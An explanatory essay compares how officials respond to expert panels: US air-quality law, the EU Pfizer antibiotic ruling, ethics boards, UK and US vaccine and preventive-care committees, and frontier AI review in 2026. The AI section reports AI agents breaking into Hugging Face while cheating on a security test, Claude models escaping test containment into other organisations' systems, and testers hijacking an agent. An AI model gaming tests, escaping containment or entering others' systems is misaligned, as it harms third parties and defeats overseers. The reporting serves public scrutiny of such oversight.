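The EPA can also avoid the duty by asking a court to strike down a rule instead of writing a new one. In November 2025 it asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the fine-particle limit of 9, arguing that the previous administration had not done the thorough review the Act required. If the agency had raised the limit itself, it would have had to explain any important difference from CASAC's advice. A court order would restore the older, weaker limit without that explanation.

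### A ban that the EU's experts had not advised

European farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics, including virginiamycin, to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Health officials worried that virginiamycin would favour resistant bacteria in animals, and that the resistance would then spread to people. The concern was greater because virginiamycin is chemically similar to Synercid, a human medicine that the FDA approved in 1999 for certain infections resistant to vancomycin, another antibiotic (FDA, 2004).

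Denmark banned the feed antibiotic virginiamycin in early 1998, and the EU had to decide whether to do the same. In July its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), a panel of outside experts, concluded that the drug posed no "immediate risk" to public health. The law journal article *Precautionary Principle* reports that another EU scientific committee had set up a working group on antibiotic resistance, due to report around mid-1999. The Council of the European Union, in which national ministers vote, withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other feed antibiotics on 17 December 1998, without waiting for the group's report.

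This restrictive override was especially costly for two companies. Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma was the main European supplier of bacitracin zinc, another of the four drugs. Both asked the EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, to annul the ban. Two Spanish associations, one of pig producers and one of cattle breeders, supported Pfizer, according to the Spanish text of the judgment, Tribunal de Primera Instancia's *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002).

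In Pfizer Animal Health v Council, Pfizer argued that the EU had assessed the risk wrongly, misapplied the precautionary principle, failed to give proper reasons and violated the company's legitimate expectations. The court rejected all these claims in September 2002, according to UNEP (2002), a summary from the UN's environment agency.

### What the court required

The court held that SCAN's opinion did not bind the Council. It reasoned that experts have scientific authority but no democratic mandate or political responsibility, so elected governments and the EU's institutions must decide how much risk the public should accept.

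However, an institution that disregards an expert opinion has to explain why, by comparing its own findings with those in the opinion. The court required this explanation to be at least equal to the opinion in scientific level, so ministers cannot rely on public concern alone. The institution can ask the same committee for a further opinion or rely on other evidence of at least equal weight. It can also accept parts of the committee's analysis while rejecting the conclusion.

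The court thought the Council had met this standard. Ministers had used parts of SCAN's own analysis, along with reports from international and national bodies that were concerned about antibiotics in feed. The judges examined whether the Council's reasoning was consistent with the evidence it cited and whether the Council had made an obvious error, without trying to settle whether the Council or SCAN was right about resistance.

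Nobody had proved that virginiamycin in feed caused resistance in people, as the court acknowledged in a press release reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The Council relied on the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a serious risk before the evidence is complete. The court accepted this but held that a ban cannot be based on conjecture and that the risk must be adequately supported by the scientific data available at the time.

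SCAN's finding of no immediate risk left room for the Council's decision, because it did not rule out a later risk. Resistance that has spread through bacteria is hard to reverse, which is a good argument for acting early. But SCAN had examined Denmark's evidence and did not think it justified the Danish ban, and the Council could have waited about six months for the working group's report. In May 1999 the EU's Scientific Steering Committee recommended phasing out growth promoters related to human medicines. That supports the Council's judgement, although ministers could not have relied on it in December 1998.

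The United States, by contrast, let farmers keep using virginiamycin while it studied the risk. The FDA announced a risk assessment shortly after it approved Synercid in 1999 and was still reporting on it in November 2004. The EU, meanwhile, extended its policy to ban all antibiotic growth promoters from 2006. The comparison does not show which approach was better for health, but it does show how much the decision depended on who had to bear the burden of uncertainty. While scientists studied the risk, the manufacturer lost its European market and the American public remained exposed.

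In the companion case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), SCAN had not given an opinion on bacitracin zinc before the ban, so the Council had no specific opinion to answer. The Court of First Instance upheld this ban too, but it held that institutions could proceed without the committee only in exceptional circumstances and with other adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity. This makes it harder for officials to avoid the duty to answer their experts by not asking for advice. The FDA has much more freedom to skip its panels.

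### Comparing the two duties

The table compares the two duties as the courts applied them in these cases.

| | Clean Air Act | EU law after the Pfizer ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The EPA, in the proposed and final rules | The EU institution that takes the decision |
| What triggers the duty | An important difference from CASAC's recommendations | Disregarding a scientific committee's opinion |
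| Standard for the reasons | A sound scientific reason for rejecting a scientific conclusion, or a rational policy reason | A scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion |
| Who checks | The D.C. Circuit | The EU courts |
| If the reasons fail | The court can return the standard to the EPA and leave it in force | The court can annul the measure |

Congress wrote the American duty to answer expert advice into a statute for one committee, the EPA's Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC). European judges derived a similar duty from the general rule that EU institutions must give reasons for their decisions, so it can apply to other scientific committees and products. The American duty has the advantage of being explicit, so EPA officials know from the start of a review that they must answer CASAC, and when.

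The European and American standards differ less in practice than in wording. The European one sounds tougher because it directly compares the quality of the regulator's reasons with that of the experts' opinion, but both courts let officials set the acceptable level of risk, and neither decides which side has the better science. The ozone case suggests one practical difference. The EPA could answer CASAC with a policy judgement because CASAC had been unclear about the basis for its advice, whereas the European court required the Council to respond to SCAN's findings even though the final decision was political.

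The greater difference is who can bring a case. In the ozone litigation, the EPA was sued both by people who wanted a stricter limit and by people who wanted a weaker one. Under the EU treaty then in force, a private party challenging a general measure had to show that it affected them individually. Pfizer could show this because the ban had cut short a procedure in which it was seeking a new authorisation for virginiamycin. If ministers had instead kept a drug on the market against SCAN's advice, a patients' group would have found this much harder to show.

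A later treaty relaxed the rule for some measures, and national governments never had to meet it. Companies were much better able than the public to enforce the rule, so it was a stronger check on restrictive overrides than on permissive ones.

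## Panels whose decisions bind

Under American air-pollution law and EU law, officials can overrule their expert advisers if they give good enough reasons. Other laws give a panel's decision legal force whether or not the official agrees. Research ethics boards, the United Kingdom's vaccination committee and two American health panels all have some power of this kind. They differ in whom they bind, what they can require, and how easily an official can replace their members.

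### Research ethics boards

An institutional review board (IRB) checks whether a study on people treats its participants ethically and keeps their risks reasonable. Many universities and hospitals have their own. In the United States, most federally funded studies on people need a board's approval, and the FDA has similar rules for trials of drugs and devices.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution* (45 CFR 46.112), university officials can review and reject a study that their institutional review board (IRB) has approved. But they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". The FDA's rule, in the eCFR's *Review by institution*, has the same wording.

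The board can block a study but cannot compel anyone to carry one out. The institution's officials can stop a study the board has approved, but they cannot allow one it has rejected. Representative Holifield's failed 1957 amendment would have given the ACRS much the same veto over reactors.

Requiring two approvals lets fewer dangerous studies through but blocks more good ones. Suppose the board and the officials would each wrongly pass 10 percent of dangerous studies and wrongly refuse 10 percent of good ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of dangerous studies get through, but 19 percent of good ones fail. In practice officials usually rely on the board's judgement, so the mistakes are not independent and both effects are smaller. A one-way veto therefore best suits decisions where a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal.

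The harm from wrongly refusing a study, like the harm from wrongly refusing a drug, is hard to see, whereas a volunteer's death makes people ask why the board approved the study. Board members therefore have more reason to fear approving too much than refusing too much, and their institution cannot overrule an overcautious board. Its officials can only change the study until the board accepts it or ask the board to reconsider.

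Every study also has to wait for approval, including the harmless ones. Studies at several hospitals used to wait longer, because each hospital's board could hold up its own site or ask for different changes. Since 2020, federal rules have required most federally funded studies at several American institutions to use a single board. The change suggests that the government thought the burden of repeated reviews outweighed their benefit. The single board can still refuse a study, so the change did not weaken the veto.

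### The UK's vaccination committee

The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) advises British health ministers on vaccines. Its advice had no legal force until April 2009, when regulations for England turned some of its recommendations into duties. The regulations (Department of Health, 2009) require the health secretary to arrange for qualifying recommendations to be carried out "so far as is reasonably practicable". The government wanted to give people a legally enforceable right to recommended vaccines.

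To qualify, a recommendation must meet five conditions, which stand in *Obligation on the Secretary of State to ensure implementation of JCVI recommendations*:

- It concerns a new national vaccination programme or a change to an existing one.
- It comes from the full committee, not a subcommittee.
- It answers a question that the health secretary referred to the committee.
- It rests on an assessment showing that the vaccination is cost-effective.
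- It does not concern vaccination for travel or for people's jobs.

All the JCVI's other decisions are "merely advisory", according to the journal article *The United Kingdom Joint Committee on Vaccination*.

The duty falls on the health secretary and can require the government to provide a vaccine, whereas an ethics board's veto blocks something from going ahead. It does not oblige anyone to be vaccinated or stop a company from selling a vaccine. The medicines regulator decides whether a vaccine is safe enough to sell.

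Referral gives ministers the most control. A health secretary who expects an expensive answer can avoid the duty by not asking the question. But the committee can raise a subject itself. Under its terms of reference from before its 2013 reconstitution, quoted by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), it was to advise on any vaccination matters it considered appropriate. Such advice does not bind the minister, but if the committee publishes it, the public can see that the minister has not asked for a binding answer.

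Once the minister has asked for a recommendation, a tight budget is no longer a good reason to refuse a vaccine that the committee finds cost-effective. If a vaccine works well but is too expensive to pass the cost test, the committee can praise it without creating any duty, and the manufacturer has a reason to cut its price. The words "reasonably practicable" also give the minister some leeway, for instance if there are not enough doses. The duty ends if the committee withdraws its recommendation, but the regulations do not let the minister end it by disagreeing.

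### The Preventive Services Task Force

The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteers from outside the government, grades preventive care, such as cancer screening, according to the evidence that it helps patients. Under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, most insurers must cover services graded A or B at no cost to the patient. A majority of the Task Force can therefore impose costs on insurers that had no part in the decision.

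According to The Regulatory Review's *Expert Officers Under Political Supervision*, the law calls the Task Force "independent" and requires its ratings to be, "to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". Braidwood Management, a Texas business that objected to covering some of the services, argued that this independence made the arrangement unconstitutional.

The argument depended on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, under which the president nominates principal officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress can let a department head appoint inferior officers, who have a superior in the government. The Senate had not confirmed the Task Force's members, so their grades could bind insurers only if the members were inferior officers or not officers at all.

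The government first argued that the members were only employees, not officers, and that the law had made their ratings binding much as regulations sometimes adopt a private organisation's technical standards. It dropped this argument on appeal, and the case came to depend on whether the members had a superior.

According to the summary of the US Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the trial court found that members of the US Preventive Services Task Force had no superior supervising them, even though the health secretary could remove them at will. In June 2023, while the government was appealing, the secretary approved the existing appointments and began choosing new members personally. Until then, the director of an agency within the health department had chosen them. The appeals court still ruled for Braidwood. It thought the members could not be independent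 and free from political pressure if the secretary supervised them.

On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion relied on the health secretary's powers to remove members at will and to review their recommendations before they bind insurers, which takes at least a year. According to the Court's summary, the secretary can use that time to direct that a recommendation he disagrees with not be "in effect", or can set up a formal review process. The members therefore cannot make a final decision unless the secretary lets them.

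Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch, dissented. According to the Federalist Society's summary, he argued that Congress had not clearly given the secretary the power to appoint the members, and that they were principal officers who needed the Senate's approval.

The ruling kept free preventive care in place by finding that the Task Force was less independent than the statute's wording suggests. Its grades bind insurers but not the health secretary. The members can still use their own judgement when they write a recommendation, but the secretary can stop it from taking effect and can dismiss them.

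### The Task Force after the ruling

The ruling benefited Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines whom President Trump had appointed secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS). In April 2026 Kennedy told a House committee that the Task Force had been "lackadaisical". Luhby (2026) reported in *RFK Jr. wants to add specialists to preventive care panel* that it had not met for more than a year by then. Recommendations on autism screening, kidney disease and breast cancer medication had stalled. Supporters of the Task Force said that Kennedy had sidelined it, which would make his department partly responsible for the inactivity he criticized.

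That month HHS asked for new members and encouraged specialists such as cardiologists and anaesthesiologists to apply. Most Task Force members had been primary care doctors. Aaron Carroll, who heads the health research organisation AcademyHealth, replied that the Task Force covers 92 topics and no specialist has deep expertise in all of them. He also thought the notice had lowered the requirements, because it asked for an ability to review evidence, whereas earlier notices had asked for expertise in patient care and prevention. Specialists might well improve some recommendations, but they may also benefit if insurers have to pay for more of the tests their specialty performs.

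On 11 May Kennedy dismissed the chair, John Wong, and the vice chair, Esa Davis. Luhby's later article, *RFK Jr. terminates heads of preventive services task force amid overhaul* (2026), reports that Kennedy wrote in his letters that he wanted to avoid "uncertainty that could jeopardize the validity of future Task Force actions". He did not specify the risk in the letters. According to HealthDay's *RFK Jr. Fires Two Leaders of Major U.S. Health Task Force* (2026), Kennedy wrote that their performance was not the reason, and officials told the two that the Biden administration had appointed them "prematurely". Both accepted an invitation to reapply. Given the years of litigation over appointments, Kennedy may plausibly have wanted to remove legal doubt, but he could have reappointed them the same day.

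Wong and a former chair, Michael Silverstein, also said that the administration had blocked the Task Force from publishing a recommendation on self-testing for cervical cancer. If so, the interference came earlier than the step the Supreme Court described. Preventing publication hides the disagreement from the public, who could still see the experts' advice if a recommendation were blocked after it was published.

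Eight of the Task Force's seats, half the total, were empty in May. In September, Health Secretary Kennedy appointed eight new members, according to KSL's *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee*. The appointments gave him a large say over future grades without his having to overrule any published ones.

### The vaccine committee and its list

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends how Americans should use vaccines. The Surgeon General set it up in 1964. Its legal basis is a general power to appoint advisory councils, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It reports to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, whose director normally decides whether to adopt its recommendations.

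Congress made ACIP's votes binding for one programme, Vaccines for Children. It began in 1994 and buys vaccines for children who are uninsured, on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) or Native American, and for some whose insurance does not cover vaccines. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, the health secretary "shall use" the list that ACIP establishes and revises when buying and delivering these vaccines. Doctors who join agree to follow the committee's schedule, except where they judge it medically inappropriate or where state law, including any religious exemption, provides otherwise.

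The statute does not let the secretary write the list, but it leaves him some freedom. For example, he may decline a contract with a manufacturer, although he must provide enough vaccine for every eligible child if it is available.

ACIP's vote binds the children's programme directly. Private insurers must also cover the vaccines the committee recommends, but only after the CDC director adopts the recommendation.

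Congress gave the list this legal force but did little to protect the committee that writes it. The Vaccines for Children law does not specify how many members ACIP has, what expertise they need, how long they serve or when the secretary may remove them.

### Seventeen dismissals

On 27 May 2025 Kennedy, without consulting ACIP, ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 ACIP members, citing their financial ties to drug companies and a need to restore public trust. Two days later he began appointing replacements. The dates and votes below come from *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in a later challenge to these changes.

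The new committee changed three sets of recommendations within six months:

- In June 2025 it voted that manufacturers should stop using thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, in flu vaccines.
- In September it moved COVID vaccination from "routine" to "shared clinical decision-making". For a routine vaccine, doctors vaccinate unless there is a reason not to. Under the second label, they discuss each case with the patient or parent, and there is no default.
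- In December it voted 8–3 to make hepatitis B vaccination an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. This included the dose that babies receive at birth.

The CDC adopted each change. An outside observer comparing votes with decisions would have recorded perfect agreement between the agency and its panel.

Kennedy's concern about conflicts of interest was legitimate, because a member with money in a vaccine company should not vote on its products. But he could have removed only the members with conflicts or barred them from particular votes. Removing everyone at once changed the committee's views as well as its members' financial ties. He also removed some medical organisations from the committee's working groups, calling them special interests.

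Officials also bypassed the new committee. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of vaccines recommended as routine for all children from 17 to 11. President Trump had asked for a review of other countries' schedules, and O'Neill relied on talks with officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark and on recommendations from three senior American health officials. He did not use the usual ACIP process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026).

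### The court rulings

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 and widened their case as the changes continued. Judge Brian Murphy, a Biden appointee in Massachusetts, refused to dismiss it in January 2026. On 16 March he granted a stay suspending 13 of the 15 appointments, the votes the new members had taken, and O'Neill's memo while the case continued.

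Murphy found that the medical groups were likely to win on two grounds. The government had changed the schedule without going through ACIP, and it had replaced the members without the screening it had used for decades. On the second ground, he applied the balance requirement in the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that he examined each appointee's qualifications and found some "distinctly unqualified".

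The ruling relied on the Act's balance requirement, which applies to advisory committees. But the Braidwood ruling had treated members of a panel with binding effects as government officers, which raised the question of whether ACIP was still an advisory committee under the Act. The government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) records that the medical groups said it was, because ACIP "remains a primarily advisory body" whose recommendations usually need the CDC director's agreement. To defend the committee's independence, the groups had to play down its power, since a panel with more binding force might lose the protection that let them challenge the appointments.

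The government appealed in April but contested only the stay on the 13 appointments. It told the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, that the order stopped ACIP from meeting because any new members would probably face a legal challenge too. According to the Cyprus Mail, Chief Judge David Barron said at the 6 October hearing that Murphy had given no legal basis for blocking the appointees, and that it was unclear what harm the order was meant to prevent. A court could reasonably suspend the votes and still let the members serve, since new votes could be challenged. The medical groups' lawyer argued that the stay on appointments protected public health.

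The First Circuit had not ruled by mid-November. On 30 October the CDC published a notice asking for nominations to the committee, according to Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a blog post sympathetic to the administration's aims. The notice weakens the government's claim that it could not rebuild the committee while the order stood. Experts had already said that nothing prevented Kennedy from appointing members by the proper procedure, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, citing the Guardian.

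In August, Trump signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. A president can recommend this, but the statute's wording still requires the children's programme to use ACIP's list.

### When a binding panel cannot meet

ACIP last met in December 2025. By mid-November 2026 the government had cancelled three meetings, and the next was scheduled for February 2027. A law that gives legal effect to a panel's vote also has to work when the panel doesn't vote, and the four arrangements handle this differently.

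| Panel | Whom its decisions bind | How an official can still avoid them | If the panel cannot meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | The institution's officials, who cannot approve a study it refused | No way to approve a refused study | New studies that need its approval cannot start |
| UK vaccination committee | The health secretary, for England | Not referring the question | Ministers acquire no new duties |
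| Preventive Services Task Force | Most health insurers | Blocking a recommendation before it binds, or replacing members | Existing grades continue |
| ACIP | The federal children's vaccine programme and its doctors | Replacing members | The existing list continues |

An official gains nothing by leaving an ethics board empty, because the research stops. When one of the other three panels is idle, its old decisions stay in force and it makes no new ones. That suits an official who wants no new obligations, but not one who wants to remove existing ones, as Kennedy did with vaccines. This may be why the government wanted ACIP to meet again.

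Patients may have to pay for a vaccine that the FDA has approved but ACIP has not recommended. The FDA approved mFLUSIVA, Moderna's new flu vaccine, for people aged 50 and over in August 2026. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who paid $40 for it because his insurer said it had no ACIP recommendation. For insurance plans that run by the calendar year, a recommendation in December 2026 could have made coverage compulsory from January 2028, while one in January 2027 could delay that until January 2029. Insurers can choose to cover the vaccine earlier. Some states also bar pharmacists from giving a vaccine without ACIP's recommendation.

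These problems come partly from the court's order, partly from the way Kennedy replaced the members, and partly from tying so many other rules to a single committee. Insurers, pharmacists and the children's programme all depend on ACIP's recommendations, so a dispute over its membership affects them all at once.

### Control through appointments

An official who disagrees with an advisory panel can reject its advice and take the criticism. If the panel's vote is legally binding, the official may be unable to reject it and has to change the vote instead, most simply by changing who votes. The dispute therefore moves from the decision to the appointments. Outsiders can examine the meeting, transcript and count behind a vote against a vaccine, but they may have only a press release about the choice of one doctor over another.

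The history of ACIP fits this explanation but does not prove that binding force caused the dismissals. Kennedy was willing to bypass the committee as well as replace it, and most of its recommendations needed the CDC's agreement anyway. EPA administrators have also replaced their air-pollution advisers, although the law only requires the EPA to explain any departure from their advice. An official may want a friendly panel because its support is useful in public and in court. Binding force gives the official another reason, because the panel's vote can also decide what a programme buys.

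Ethics boards have largely avoided capture through appointments. There are many of them, and each decides only about particular studies, so controlling one brings much less power than controlling a national panel with binding votes. An institution's officials can also reject a study that its board has approved, which gives them less reason to fight over the board's seats.

### The case for a power to remove

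The strongest objection to protecting panel members from removal is that people who make binding decisions should answer to someone. Voters cannot remove them, so an elected official, or someone that official supervises, should be able to. In Braidwood, the Supreme Court praised this "chain of political accountability", as quoted in Rieders Travis' *Constitutional Law Article II Appointments Clause U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*. The task force's members answer to the health secretary, who answers to the president.

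Critics of Murphy's ruling make a similar argument about ACIP. *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate* (2026) called the order a threat to democratic accountability. It appeared in Malone News, the newsletter of Robert Malone, one of Kennedy's appointees to the committee. Retsef Levi, another appointee, questioned how a judge could assess the qualifications of vaccine advisers, in an interview quoted in *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (tdefender, 2026). That newsletter is linked to an advocacy group that Kennedy once led. Both men have a stake in the outcome, but Levi's question is fair, because judges are better at checking whether an official followed a selection procedure than at ranking doctors by their knowledge of vaccines.

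The argument for accountability is convincing when a panel spends public or private money. A committee could favour an industry, ignore new evidence or stop doing its work, and someone should be able to remove its members if it does. Most people who support Kennedy's critics would probably want a secretary to have the power to dismiss a panel that had sold its votes.

But a health secretary can be accountable for a panel's decisions without the power to replace all its members at will. The secretary could already stop a particular Task Force recommendation from binding insurers. A secretary who does so takes responsibility for one visible decision that voters can judge. Dismissing members affects every later decision, including ones the secretary has never considered, and can discourage the remaining members from disagreeing. Congress could keep the secretary's power to block a recommendation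 but allow removal only for misconduct or neglect of duty. It could also stagger members' terms so that no secretary could replace a whole panel in a week.

Such limits might conflict with the Braidwood ruling, which relied on both the power to block the members' decisions and the power to remove them when it found that they were inferior officers. If members could not be removed at will, a court might decide that they needed presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. That would slow every appointment and could leave seats empty, but it would also make it harder for one official to remake a panel alone. A one-way veto might not avoid the problem, because a federal panel whose refusals are final also exercises government power.

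## Who reviews frontier AI systems now, and with what power

As of December 2026, companies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union do not need a public body's permission to train or release a frontier AI system, so officials have no expert panel's verdict to override. Outside experts do examine these systems, but mostly on terms that the developers helped to write.

Two sets of incidents in 2026 increased the demand for outside review. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems. Much safety testing still took place inside the developers in November, according to Kumari's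 *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act gives outside experts a formal role in enforcement. The European Commission set up a scientific panel to advise national authorities and its own AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members for two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* reports that members serve in a personal capacity and that no more than three can be nationals of the same country.

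The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, a law firm's copy of the legal text, members can issue an alert if they have reason to suspect that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. Under Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, at least a simple majority of the members (31 of 60) must support the alert, and they must give reasons.

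The panel controls only whether to issue an alert. The Commission then "may exercise the powers" that the Act gives it to investigate, so it can also decide to do nothing. It can demand documents, test the model, and ask the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can also fine a company that does not comply. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

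After a special meeting on 9 October, the AI Act's scientific panel contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent incidents. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November the Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and invited them to suggest topics for future work. It does not mention any alerts.

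It is unclear whether the Commission would have to explain ignoring an alert. The Pfizer ruling on feed antibiotics suggests that it would, but Pfizer had a ban to challenge. If the Commission took no action on an alert, it would be much harder for anyone to bring a case.

Some members also have ties to the companies they might warn about. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, runs Apollo Research, which tests models inside OpenAI under an agreement with the company. He could vote on an alert about a developer that decides what his staff may see. Excluding everyone in that position would deprive the panel of much of its practical knowledge, because few people have tested unreleased frontier models. A more proportionate rule would require members to disclose such ties and abstain from particular votes.

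### Government testers in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models for their governments. They employ their own technical staff, so they resemble the FDA's reviewers more than its advisory panels. FDA reviewers can require a company's data before a drug goes on sale, but OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary. A developer that dislikes the testing can provide less access or stop taking part.

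In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. The testers found two security flaws, which they first thought were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

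This is good evidence that government testers can find serious problems a developer has missed, but weaker evidence that they influence releases. CAISI had early access to the product, but its team attacked the version OpenAI had already released. The testers were helping the company fix the product, and nobody had asked them whether it should be on sale. The published account also comes from OpenAI, which chose which examples to describe.

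### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of fixing any problems.

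The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the passage on the auditor, who assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is a narrower job than judging whether a model is safe, because the controls could all work as designed and still miss a danger that nobody had designed them for. The auditor reports to the company's board committee.

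Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set up a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies said they would meet regularly to agree on standards, and wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. A law could require companies to publish the auditor's findings or send them to a regulator, which the accord does not require.

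State legislators have also turned to private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 relies on them. Two California bills from 2025 also dealt with private reviewers. SB 813 began as a plan to have the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, who would then have gained a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a plan to make AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would take reports of misconduct. Neither plan set up a public panel to rule on particular models.

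### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators would work inside his company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. Outside testers had usually examined a model shortly before its release. An embedded evaluator can also follow a model's training, read internal records and ask staff why they made particular choices.

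An earlier investigation shows why this access matters. After the Hugging Face attack, two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days, up from an initial two. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

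Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and Faculty seems not to meet that standard. Anthropic acknowledges that the rules on access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

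OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking at whether models try to undermine the company's control over them and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
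- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models during training. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work.

Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, even though it has an interest in presenting that access favourably. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation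 with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask the company to confirm things they learn informally. OpenAI and Transluce have also agreed that they intend to do a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

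Companies have good reason to limit what outside assessors see at first, since assessors could take valuable secrets to a rival, but the limits also affect what they can find. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour across OpenAI's models, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed work was narrower. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the pilots but argues that none of the four pilots will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The post also quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who recalled that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left, after Altman had publicly promised far more.

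### What the evaluators may publish

The evaluators' other weakness is that they need the company's cooperation to publish. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the report, so readers could at least take it into account.

In September Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their editorial independence days later. But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators control their conclusions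 and what they publish. For new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it does not seek to approve the full text of reports but does redact confidential information.

The terms of the November pilots are better than METR's were in June. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

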